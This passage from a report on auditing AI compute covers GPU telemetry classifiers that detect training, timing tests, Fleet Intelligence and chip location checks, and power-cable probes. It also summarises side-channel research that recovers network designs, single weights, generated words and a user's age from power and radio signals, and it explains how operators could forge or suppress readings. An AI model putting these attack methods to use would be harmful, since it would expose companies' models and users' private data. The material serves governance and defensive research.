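| Timers that measure how long a piece of GPU work takes | Inaccurate, and NVIDIA advises against them |
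| Readings through the management controller | "Card health" only |
| Readings through a GPU driver on the operator's own system | NVIDIA tells operators not to install one |
| NVML inside the tenant's virtual machine | Works at least for attestation |

With confidential computing on, an operator can still measure how much electricity a server uses, and someone with a probe can measure the current in the GPU's power cables.

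Developers need counters to speed up programs that will later run in confidential mode, so NVIDIA provides a separate mode, CC-DevTools, in which they work. This mode is unsuitable for secrets, although NVIDIA's accounts of how much protection remains differ. The white paper describes full protection except for the paths that the developer tools need, with encryption still on, while the blog post describes the mode as having "security protections disabled".

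A GPU in developer mode accepts work without waiting for attestation, which could mislead a tenant who skips the check. If the tenant runs it, the GPU "will be clearly identified, and the attestation will fail", according to the release notes. So a company can't collect performance counters on a GPU and pass attestation at the same time. It also can't switch modes briefly for an auditor in the middle of a job, because switching requires a reset that wipes the GPU's memory.

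### What an auditor gains and loses

Suppose an AI company rents GPUs from a cloud company and promises to use them only for inference. If the AI company runs an inference program that the auditor has examined, and both the virtual machine and the GPU pass attestation, the auditor has good evidence that it is keeping its promise, without seeing any user's prompts. This evidence doesn't depend on the cloud company's honesty, and it is far stronger than any evidence from cache misses.

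If the company runs a program that the auditor hasn't examined, attestation of the GPU shows only that the hardware is genuine. The auditor would normally turn to telemetry, but some classifiers that distinguish training from inference rely on performance counters, so they can't work in confidential mode. The cloud company can still supply the number of GPUs, the rental period and the electricity use. But it can't see inside the virtual machine, so it can provide much less evidence than is assumed in proposals to make cloud companies the record keepers of AI regulation.

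Attestation has another advantage when a company owns its data center, because the signature comes from the chip, not from software the company controls. But the company has unlimited time with the hardware, and NVIDIA's guarantees don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Attesting some GPUs also doesn't show what the company does with the rest, so auditors also need a complete inventory of the company's GPUs.

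### Running the monitor inside

Supporters of hardware-based checks reply that the monitor could run inside the protected environment. An auditor and a company would agree on a small program that observes a training run and releases only a few facts, such as the total computation used. Attestation would show the auditor that an unaltered copy of this program had produced the figures, while the code and data would stay hidden.

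O'Gara and colleagues propose private, verifiable reports of this kind. Besides the amount of computation, the reports could cover the data and training techniques a developer used, or the deployed instances of a model. Outside evaluators could also test a model without receiving its weights.

On current NVIDIA GPUs, a monitor inside the virtual machine couldn't use the performance counters, because confidential mode also disables them for the tenant. It would have to watch the commands that the training software sends to the GPU, or count the arithmetic operations in software. NVIDIA could perhaps design a GPU whose counters only the monitor can read. With one tenant per GPU, the counters couldn't expose another customer's work, and the operator couldn't read them. The main possible leak would then be the monitor's report, which would contain only the agreed facts.

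O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is unsolved. The hardware would have to resist physical tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including governments. A badly designed mechanism could expose companies' trade secrets or become a tool for surveillance of citizens. The mechanism would also have to work across different chips and cluster layouts, and keep working as these change. New hardware features take a long time to reach the market, so O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers need to develop them before governments know exactly which reports they will want.

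## Detecting AI training from basic GPU readings

Performance counters are hard for an auditor to get, but every recent NVIDIA GPU also reports simpler figures, such as power draw and temperature, through NVML. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari showed that nine of these readings are enough to distinguish AI training from other work about 98% of the time. An auditor could rely on this method only if the readings arrive unaltered and training is fairly common among the monitored GPUs, since otherwise most alarms would be false. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already collects much of the same data from more than 100,000 GPUs, though NVIDIA designed it for maintenance.

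### The experiment

Rahman and Tajdari ran AI jobs and unrelated programs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center GPU. Their 867 training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Taking the nine readings once a second did not measurably slow the programs.

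They cut each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window. Most are simple, such as the average, maximum and spread of each reading. Others describe change over time, such as whether power rises and falls at regular intervals, how quickly memory use grows, and how often the GPU goes idle.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified the windows. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window, such as whether average power exceeds a certain level, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the window shows training. The researchers fitted the forest to four fifths of the runs, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every run had been used for testing. They never divided a run's windows between fitting and testing, because windows from the same run are so alike that doing so would have inflated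 the score.

The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognized 98.9% of the AI training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted statistics, reached 89.8%, so combinations of readings evidently matter. Five-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones. Accuracy falls when operators disguise their work. In the hardest cases that were missing from the data used to fit the classifier, it was between 43% and 87%.

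The runs were short. Together they took about 117 hours of GPU time, or five minutes each on average.

Rahman and Tajdari also checked whether NVML reports power correctly, by running a desktop computer from a smart plug that measured the whole machine. Over 13 ordinary workloads, they found that

power at the wall ≈ 0.97 × power reported by NVML + 76 watts

When the GPU's power reading was 300 watts, the whole computer drew about 367 watts, with a typical error of 38 watts. Each extra watt in the reading corresponded to roughly one more at the wall, and the rest of the machine drew a constant 76 watts. This is good evidence that the readings are accurate on a computer that nobody has tampered with.

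### How training differs from inference

Training, including the backward pass, takes about three times as much energy as running inference on the same text. But an auditor can't apply this ratio directly, because the readings don't show how much text the GPU processed. A GPU running inference on three times as much text could use just as much energy as one that is training.

Arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory, doesn't reliably identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari measured it for 286 non-training setups on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. A language model processing a long prompt was almost indistinguishable from training because it handles many words at once. A model generating its answer was easy to tell apart because it produces one word fragment at a time and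 spends much of its time waiting for memory.

A classifier that distinguishes training from inference needs to follow the readings over time. Training repeats the same steps for every batch, which can produce a regular rhythm in the power readings. Inference depends more on when requests arrive, so it tends to have more idle periods and abrupt changes.

The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari intend for deployment first decides whether the GPU is doing AI work at all, mostly from the levels of readings such as peak memory use and sustained power. If so, it then distinguishes training from inference using only patterns over time. Ignoring figures such as average power at this stage stops the classifier from memorizing the typical wattage of particular GPUs, which would not carry over to new ones.

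Training on several GPUs leaves further traces because the GPUs exchange results at every step. Rahman and Tajdari report that the classifier learned to recognize this traffic. None of the nine readings measures traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in a server, so the classifier presumably detected it through its effects on power and utilization.

### Unfamiliar GPUs and unfamiliar programs

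A regulator will often have to monitor GPU models that did not exist when it built its classifier. To test how the forest handles unfamiliar models, Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to data from eight GPU models and applied it to the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. It made no errors on eight of the nine. On the B200, its accuracy was 99.4% according to the paper's text and 99.8% according to the paper's table.

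Classifiers trained on data from a single GPU model were less accurate on other models. Accuracy stayed above 90% between data-center GPUs, but a classifier trained on data from a consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-center hardware. A regulator would therefore need samples from a range of GPUs, though not from every model on the market.

These scores are higher than the overall 98.2%, probably because the classifier had already seen many of the programs running on other GPUs. When the researchers instead left out one program at a time, using only undisguised work, accuracy averaged 97.6%. That is still high, but the average combines programs that the classifier nearly always gets right with a few that it may repeatedly get wrong.

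The experiments leave out much of what happens in a real data center. The largest machine had eight GPUs, far fewer than a large training run uses. The tests did not include inference services that handle many users at once, which are a large part of an AI company's work and could cause false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, so the classifier would need new data for chips from AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon.

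### How many alarms would be real

In the experiment, 62% of the runs were training, and 97.4% of the classifier's alarms were correct. Most monitored GPUs in the real world might be doing something else. Suppose that 1% of windows are training, and take 10,000 windows:

- 100 are training, and the classifier flags 98.9% of them, or about 99.
- 9,900 are not, and it flags 3.06% of them, or about 303.

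That makes 402 alarms, of which 99 are real, or about one in four. In general, if p is the share of windows that are training, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

share of alarms that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

| Share of windows that are training | Alarms per 10,000 windows | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,098 | 97% |
| 10% | 1,264 | 78% |
| 1% | 402 | 25% |
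| 0.1% | 316 | 3% |

If training made up 1% of workloads, the false-positive rate would have to fall from about 3% to 1% before half the alarms were real. An auditor can lower this rate by requiring a higher probability before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator searching for secret training would choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would choose a high one to avoid accusing its customers.

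An auditor can look at many windows before acting. One GPU produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day, and a serious training run lasts for weeks. If errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.0306³, or about one in 35,000, so isolated mistakes would hardly matter.

A classifier that detects training from GPU readings is unlikely to make independent errors. An inference program that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next, and if a customer runs that program on a thousand GPUs, they may all raise false alarms all day. Longer observation averages out random errors but not repeated ones like these. The auditor would then have to check other evidence, such as job schedules, or ask the customer what the program does. The classifier is still useful for choosing which jobs to ask about.

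### More detailed readings at a much higher cost

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence about AI models from performance counters. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the system reads 24 counters through Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA profiling tool, and identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. Its code page (sept-usc, *Wave*) lists tests on an H100 and two consumer GPUs.

The counters add 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, a slowdown no data center could accept all day. An auditor could still use the method for a spot check, but ten minutes of normal work would take between two and nine hours. The operator would also have to leave confidential mode off and give the auditor permission to read the counters.

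The two systems' accuracy figures aren't comparable. Xu and colleagues distinguish between families of inference workloads, which may be harder than separating training from everything else. Their method might suit an auditor who already knows that a company is running inference and wants to know what kind.

### Timing a test computation

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works only if the GPU's readings haven't been falsified. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to do without readings from the GPU. In the hardest case they consider, the auditor can trust neither the GPU nor the computer that contains it. The auditor sends the GPU a freshly generated problem and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer takes longer because both jobs compete for the same parts of the chip.

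They built four such tests:

| Test | What the GPU has to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle search | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target value | Constant high power use |
| Repeated squaring | Square a large number again and again, each step using the last result | Constant moderate power use |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two huge matrices on the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models | Constant high power use |
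| Memory check | Hash data that has to stay in the GPU's own memory | 60 gigabytes of that memory |

The time it takes to solve a puzzle depends partly on luck, so the auditor needs many attempts before drawing conclusions from a delay. Repeated squaring takes nearly the same time on every attempt, and the GPU can't speed it up by splitting one chain of squarings among its cores.

In the matrix test, the auditor has to check the GPU's answer without redoing the multiplication, which takes about 70 trillion operations for two matrices of 32,768 rows and columns. Monfared and colleagues use Freivalds' algorithm. If the GPU claims that A × B = C, the auditor picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes only a few billion operations. A wrong answer passes each check at most half the time, so the probability that it passes five checks is at most 1 in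 32, or about 3%.

For the memory check, the auditor fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it asks for a calculation that needs this data. On an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead. A language model with 72 billion weights did not fit in the GPU's memory alongside the data, so an operator running one could not keep all the data there and answered noticeably late.

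The memory check hardly affected speed or power use in a ten-minute trial, while the other three checks noticeably slowed a language model running on the same GPU. But a GPU with most of its memory full of random data can't run a large legitimate model either, so the memory check seems best suited to GPUs that a company has declared idle or nearly idle.

All four tests show that a GPU is busy, and the three that stress its cores show roughly how busy, but none shows what the GPU is doing. The competing programs were all language models answering prompts, so the experiments did not test whether the method can tell training from inference. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and did not measure false alarms or missed cases. They describe the timings as indications, not proof. Their method requires much less trust than Rahman and Tajdari's but gives the auditor much less information.

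### Making the readings trustworthy

A cloud company can use basic GPU readings to vouch for its tenants, unless the tenants use confidential mode. But when the operator itself is under audit, it controls the software that reports the readings. Monfared and colleagues note that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that anyone with administrator rights on the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

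Rahman and Tajdari therefore ask for three safeguards, which would have to be built into the hardware and its firmware:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring program has to get the readings from a source the operator can't alter. This could be a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or firmware that the chip checks at each stage of starting up.
- **Signed telemetry.** A key inside the hardware signs the readings before they leave the machine. Each message also includes a fresh random number, so the operator can't pass off old readings as new ones.
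- **Secure boot of the monitor.** The hardware verifies the monitoring program, including the classifier and the code that calculates its statistics, before running it. Otherwise the operator could substitute a version that calls everything inference.

The safeguards depend on one another. A signature shows which chip sent a number and when, but if the operator can change the number before the chip signs it, the auditor receives a false reading with a valid signature. With a protected path but no signature, the operator could alter the figures on their way to the auditor.

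No GPU on the market offers all three for its power and utilization readings, as far as these papers show. Rahman and Tajdari say their work turns detecting training from a machine learning problem into a hardware security problem.

Monfared and colleagues doubt that hardware protection will hold against a determined operator. They note that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in Intel's and AMD's processors, and that recent work has defeated confidential computing at low cost. But timing tests can't replace GPU readings if the auditor needs to know whether a GPU is training.

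Even trustworthy readings from single GPUs would not reveal the size of a training run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips so that the hardware can report which GPUs are working together. The same encryption could limit the number of GPUs in one cluster. They also discuss chips that report their location and chips that stop working without a valid license.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that governments might need fewer export controls if they could see what chips were doing or where they were, because they would have less reason to ban chip sales to whole countries. They add that a government might have to be extremely confident in the monitoring before lifting existing controls, and would probably want other defenses as well.

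### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced what became Fleet Intelligence, and it made the product generally available in 2026. It is free for those who own, operate or rent the company's data-center GPUs, and is mainly meant to help them find overheating chips, faulty parts and idle capacity.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. NVIDIA lists what it monitors:

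- power, temperature, clock speeds, utilization, memory and error events on each GPU
- processor, memory, disk and network use on the server
- drivers, containers and the network links between servers.

The list includes most of the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, so a similar classifier might work on this data if the agent recorded it often enough.

The agent sends the data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Customers can view their GPUs there on a dashboard, by location or all together, and download reports. NVIDIA says the agent is read-only, so it can't change anything on the server. The agent's code is public, and customers can save a sample of the output to see what it sends. NVIDIA also collects anonymous data about faults across all customers to help predict failures.

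Fleet Intelligence also checks each GPU's firmware and settings by attestation, once a day or on request. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, which the service can only monitor. NVIDIA's description mentions signatures on the attestation data but not on the power or utilization readings. The service thus seems to provide a telemetry channel without the signed readings that Rahman and Tajdari ask for.

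In the original announcement, NVIDIA called the service opt-in and its data "customer managed and customizable". That changed in part on November 30, 2026. NVIDIA will require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The aim is to stop smugglers from diverting chips to countries where US law forbids their sale. NVIDIA did not say when the rule would start, which GPUs it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

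### The dispute over location checks

In May 2025, US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act to track exported AI chips. It would require manufacturers to verify the location of advanced chips. Some policymakers also proposed a way to switch chips off remotely. NVIDIA responded in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025), arguing that hackers would exploit them.

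In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could implement the tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

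El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a method in which reference servers around the world would measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometers from the server. A slow response is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network may be busy.

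Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. The checks also don't identify the chip's user, who may be a customer logged in from another country. Fleet Intelligence instead relies on signed reports from the chips, and Voltgrid News relays a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't.

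NVIDIA's argument about backdoors is weak against a read-only agent with public code or a server that only times replies, since neither can control the chip. It is much stronger against remote shutdown, because anyone who stole the means of control could disable a customer's machines. Lawmakers may move toward remote shutdown. The Israeli news site ynet reports in *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* that Foster plans to propose a law in early 2027 under which a chip would work only with an active license.

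### What an auditor could learn from Fleet Intelligence

| Auditor's question | Evidence from Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|
| Which GPUs does the company have? | A list of those it has enrolled |
| Are their firmware and settings genuine? | A daily signed check on newer generations |
| How hard did they work? | A history of power use and utilization, apparently unsigned |
| Were they training a model? | No direct answer, though a classifier might use the history |
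| Where are they? | A reported location |
| Who used them, and for what? | Nothing beyond what the readings suggest |

The history could help with compute accounting, since it shows how many hours the enrolled GPUs were busy. Because the data goes to NVIDIA as the agent collects it, a company would struggle to rewrite the record months later. The company could still alter the readings before the agent sends them, or leave some GPUs unenrolled.

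Many GPUs may be missing. An NVIDIA spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions of the company's GPUs were in service in approved countries. If so, the 100,000 that NVIDIA reports would be well under 1% of the total. The auditor would also need the company's permission to see its reports or a legal power to demand them. NVIDIA says customers can use the tool in audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. According to Voltgrid News, the announcement does not specify whether the bureau will receive data outside those audits.

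The readings can be sensitive even though they contain no code, weights or training data. A competitor would like to know when an AI company starts a large training run, which the classifier can detect. The readings also include memory use, and Naghibijouybari and colleagues used a similar measurement to identify the websites a user visited. A service that gathers such data from many companies is an attractive target, so it needs tight limits on who can see each company's readings.

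Poorly protected monitoring has already revealed one operator's hardware to outsiders. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 GPUs in the company's network that US law bars from export to China. Lava identified them through DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA monitoring tool meant for a data center's own staff. Outsiders can often reach the tool over the internet, sometimes without a password. Lava could not tell where in the company's facilities the GPUs were.

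## Measuring a GPU's power with the auditor's own probe

An auditor who distrusts readings that pass through an operator's software can measure the GPU from outside. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp reported telling training, inference and other work apart 97% of the time using recordings of the current in one GPU's power cable. But other researchers have used similar signals to reconstruct the designs of neural networks and, in narrower experiments, to recover weights and text. An auditor could keep the recording at a much lower sampling rate with little loss of accuracy. This would probably protect a model's weights but might still reveal its design.

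### The experiment

The probe was a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current inside. Using it doesn't require cutting the cable or installing software.

Gargiulo and Kulp used it to record ordinary work on an H200 at ten million samples a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, ten for each workload. These cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 other workloads such as sorting, multiplying matrices and sitting idle. Training accounts for 510 of the recordings, inference for 170 and other work for 250.

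The classifier works in the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's. It uses 30 statistics, 22 of which describe how the signal is spread between slow and fast variations. None depends on the absolute size of the current. The researchers always tested the classifier on language models they had not used to fit it.

Accuracy alone can flatter a classifier here, because one that always answered "training" would be right 55% of the time. The researchers therefore also give an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds):

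F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.95, for example, has an F1 of 0.87. The macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for training, inference and other work, so the rarer classes count as much as the common one. The classifier here scored a macro F1 of 0.955, while one that labelled everything "training" would score 0.24.

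### Why the weight update stands out

During the forward and backward passes of a training step, the GPU's arithmetic units are busy and the current stays fairly level. The GPU then updates the weights, reading every weight it is training from memory, changing it slightly and writing it back. This takes little arithmetic per weight, so memory speed probably limits the update and leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time.

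The current therefore dips briefly once per step. An idle GPU also gives a weak signal, but that signal is mostly fast noise, whereas the signal during an update mostly varies slowly. Inference has no update, so it doesn't produce this dip.

Nearly all of the signal from AI work lies below 20 kHz, and the phases of training differ most below 200 Hz, so the auditor may not need such a fast recording.

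### Limits of the result

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single H200, so they don't know how well the classifier would work on other GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier carried over well to new GPU models, which is encouraging.

Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. For three of the models, the researchers had to shorten the training cycle to fit it into five seconds. A very large run spread over thousands of GPUs may take more than five seconds between updates, and the auditor would then need longer recordings.

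The inference recordings cover only models processing prompts, not generating answers. Processing a long prompt is the kind of inference that most resembles training, so this was a fairly demanding test. But the experiment didn't include a commercial service, which mixes prompt processing and answer generation for many users at once.

Detection was weaker on some training that the researchers had deliberately disguised, although each disguise also made training at least 28% slower.

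The coil also can't measure steady current, because it responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles a second. So it can't show how much electricity a GPU used in a month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking whether a company's declared computing matches the total estimated from power meters. That check would need an ordinary meter alongside the probe.

### What attackers have recovered

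#### The design of a model

Companies often keep a neural network's architecture secret, including the number, type and size of its layers. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recovered the architecture with a $3 magnetic sensor a few millimeters from a GPU's power cable, almost exactly where the auditor's coil sits.

The GPU runs one layer operation after another and pauses briefly between them, so the signal drops sharply at each boundary. The length and shape of the signal between drops give clues to the operation's type and size. Maia and colleagues recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. They had to know the input size and practice on a similar GPU, but they did not need access to the computer's software.

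Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, did much the same from several meters away, using a radio antenna small enough to fit in a backpack. At one meter, they identified the type of layer running at each moment with 97.6% accuracy and recovered 94.0% of the layers' settings, such as their sizes. Accuracy on layer types was about 87% at five meters but fell to 42% at seven. The attack also worked through wood, glass and concrete.

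All five GPUs in that study were consumer cards running one network each. Xiao and colleagues note that a large language model spread over several GPUs would produce overlapping signals, which an attacker might need several antennas to separate. A coil around one GPU's cable avoids most of this overlap, so an auditor's recording could be more useful to a thief than anything picked up from the corridor.

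#### The weights

A model's weights are much harder to recover than its design. In *Kraken*, Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny image-recognition network. They held a probe at the chip of a small NVIDIA computer, chose the network's inputs themselves and typically needed 100,000 or more recordings.

They also measured an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card, from a meter away and through glass. The card was running a language model with about a billion weights. In each of three parts of the model, they assumed they already knew seven neighboring weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the right value ranked first in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They call exploiting the leak at this distance "not yet practical".

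#### Text

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each word fragment to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Kulp also worked on the audit probe. The study used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in which each of 24 layers picks 4 of 32 experts for each fragment, a choice with 35,960 possible outcomes. Two layers together allow over a billion combinations, far more than the 201,088 fragments in the model's vocabulary.

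The choices also depend on the surrounding text, so an attacker can't look up each fragment in a table. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a second neural network on 100 million fragments to turn choices back into text. On passages of 32 fragments, it identified 91.2% of the fragments correctly. But they gave it the expert choices directly and took no physical measurements. An attacker with a probe would first have to work out which experts the GPU was using.

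Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues did recover words from a physical signal, on a much simpler machine (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, 2026). They placed a probe against the circuit board directly behind the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Their classifier was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 medical and other sensitive words the model was writing. The researchers fixed the processor's speed and used a trigger signal to find the right moment in each recording. A data-center GPU answering many people at once would be a far harder target.

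### Can a slower recording protect secrets?

Gargiulo and Kulp repeated their test using fewer samples from each recording. Keeping one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second, lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.6% and the macro F1 from 0.955 to 0.928. On 930 recordings, that is about 50 mistakes instead of 32. Accuracy was lower, at 92.1%, with twice that sampling rate, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

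A signal sampled 38,000 times a second can represent variations only up to half that rate, or 19,000 cycles a second. If every attack needed faster variations, the auditor could keep the useful part of the signal and discard the dangerous part. The table lists the rates the researchers used. The first two attacks, described below, rely on the GPU's own power readings.

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (*Energon*, 2025) read the power and temperature of a data-center GPU about seven times a second through NVIDIA's software. From two minutes of readings, they could identify a language model's family with 95% accuracy, choosing among publicly available models they had measured beforehand. Choosing among known models is much easier than reconstructing an unknown design. NVIDIA responded that operators should disable such telemetry where security matters more than monitoring, for example when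 several customers share one GPU.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, estimated a user's age from power readings taken 50 times a second. They targeted a mixture-of-experts model that keeps a compressed memory of the user's earlier text. This memory affects which experts the model uses, even when the next request is the same for everyone, and using more experts takes longer. They repeated the request until the delay grew to about a second, which even a slow meter can register.

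On 60 synthetic users, the attack's age estimates were wrong by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the typical age. In a more realistic setup, the error was 9.6 years. The attack took over five minutes of measurement per user, plus calibration, and the attacker had to be able to send requests that continued the victim's session.

| Measurement | Samples a second | What it revealed |
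|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues, GPU's own readings | 7 | Which known family a model belongs to |
| Fu and colleagues, GPU's own readings | 50 | A rough estimate of a user's age |
| Xiao and colleagues, radio antenna | 10,000 after filtering | Design of a network |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, thinned | 38,000 | Training, inference or other work |
| Maia and colleagues, sensor at the power cable | 47,000 | Design of a network |
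| *Kraken*, radio antenna | 4 million | Likely values of single weights |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, full recording | 10 million | Training, inference or other work |
| Alhalawani and colleagues, probe at the processor | About 500 million | Words a model wrote |
| *Kraken*, probe at the chip | 20 billion | All weights in one small layer |

The rates are only a rough guide because the instruments measure different signals. For example, the antennas were tuned to gigahertz radio frequencies, which a coil on a power cable doesn't register.

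Thinning the signal should do the most to protect weights. The chip in the close-range *Kraken* attack ran at 920 million cycles a second, so one sample of the thinned signal would cover about 24,000 of its cycles, while the attack relied on differences within a few cycles. Averaging over many repetitions can make up for a slow meter, as it did with Intel's energy counters, but the attacker would need to know the inputs and have an enormous number of recordings.

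A model's design is much less safe, even when the audit signal is thinned. Maia and colleagues measured at the same cable and sampled at only slightly above the thinned signal's rate, while Xiao and colleagues needed about a quarter of the thinned signal's rate. However, Maia and colleagues say that sampling more slowly than they did would make short operations hard to catch. Thinning would therefore obscure the small steps first and might leave the number and size of the large layers visible.

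The risk to text is harder to judge. A model with 24 layers that writes 100 word fragments a second runs 2,400 layers a second, so the thinned signal has about 16 samples each time it runs a layer. That might be enough to leave some trace of which experts the GPU used, although none of these experiments tested this on a power cable. Serving many users at once would mix their traces and might protect them better than thinning does.

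The auditor could perhaps sample much more slowly. The phases of training differ most below 200 cycles a second, so about 400 samples a second might be enough, though most layers of a network would be too short to see at that rate. The classifier for NVML readings works with one sample a second by combining nine different measurements. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested no rate below 38,000 samples a second, and they thinned only the recordings of ordinary work, so the effect of slower sampling on detecting disguised training is unknown.

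They also didn't check what else the thinned recordings reveal. They published all the recordings with labels, so another team could easily start by testing how often a classifier picks the right one of the 17 models from the thinned signal, and whether it still can at 400 samples a second.

#### Thinning has to happen inside the probe

If a probe records at full speed and thins the data later, someone could copy the full recording in the meantime. Skipping samples during recording is not enough either, because fast variations then show up as false slow ones, an effect called aliasing, and may still reveal some of the secret. An electronic filter between the coil and the recorder would remove the fast variations before the probe stores anything, and the company could test the filter itself.

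The probe could also run the classifier and report only the resulting label. With three possible labels, each five-second report conveys at most 1.6 bits, while the full recording contains 50 million samples. Reporting only the label would protect the company far better than thinning, but the auditor could no longer look at a doubtful recording or apply a better classifier to old data. A compromise would be to keep the thinned recordings on site in a locked store that neither side can open alone.

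### Who owns, seals and guards the probe

Gargiulo and Kulp say that a probe would need rules of its own and protection against tampering. The auditor and the company have opposite worries. The auditor fears that the company will feed the probe a false signal, and the company fears that the auditor will take away more than the agreed data. A workable arrangement would have to divide control between them, perhaps like this:

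| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own and calibrate the probe | Auditor | The company can't alter the readings |
| Inspect the design and test a spare | Company | It can confirm that the filter works and that nothing else records |
| Control the connection out of the building | Company | Only the agreed data leaves |
| Sign the readings | Probe, with the auditor's key | The company can't change them on the way out |
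| Seal the coil, cable and server | Both, with separate seals | Neither side can open them unnoticed |
| Watch the equipment between visits | Cameras, or inspectors on site | Someone could move the coil to another GPU |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tamper-proof enclosures and security cameras for tracking where chips are, and the same equipment could guard probes. Metal shielding around the servers would also help the company, since *Kraken* expects it to stop attacks from a distance. The auditor's coil would still work if it were inside the shield.

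Probes on every GPU in a large data center would be expensive, so an auditor would probably use a sample. If 5% of the GPUs were secretly training a model, 60 probes placed at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95

This works only if the company can't shift its secret work to GPUs without probes. The probes are easy to see, so the auditor would have to move them without warning, and each move means opening the seals and giving inspectors access to the servers again.

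## Logs of user conversations: DeepSeek's exposed database and analysis that hides individuals

A chat service's logs contain users' words in plain text, while recovering those words from chip readings takes a great deal of work, if it is possible at all. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek log database that anyone on the internet could read. Safety teams need such logs to find misuse and check their safeguards, so Anthropic and Google have built tools that summarize large numbers of conversations without anyone reading them. The tools protect individuals fairly well, but they hide rare events, such as a single dangerous conversation.

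### An open database at DeepSeek

Wiz researchers examined the security of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek when its R1 model was attracting worldwide attention. They found about 30 DeepSeek addresses on the internet, most of them ordinary pages such as the chatbot and its documentation. Two machines also accepted connections on unusual ports, which led to a database with no password. Fortune (2025) reported that the search took minutes.

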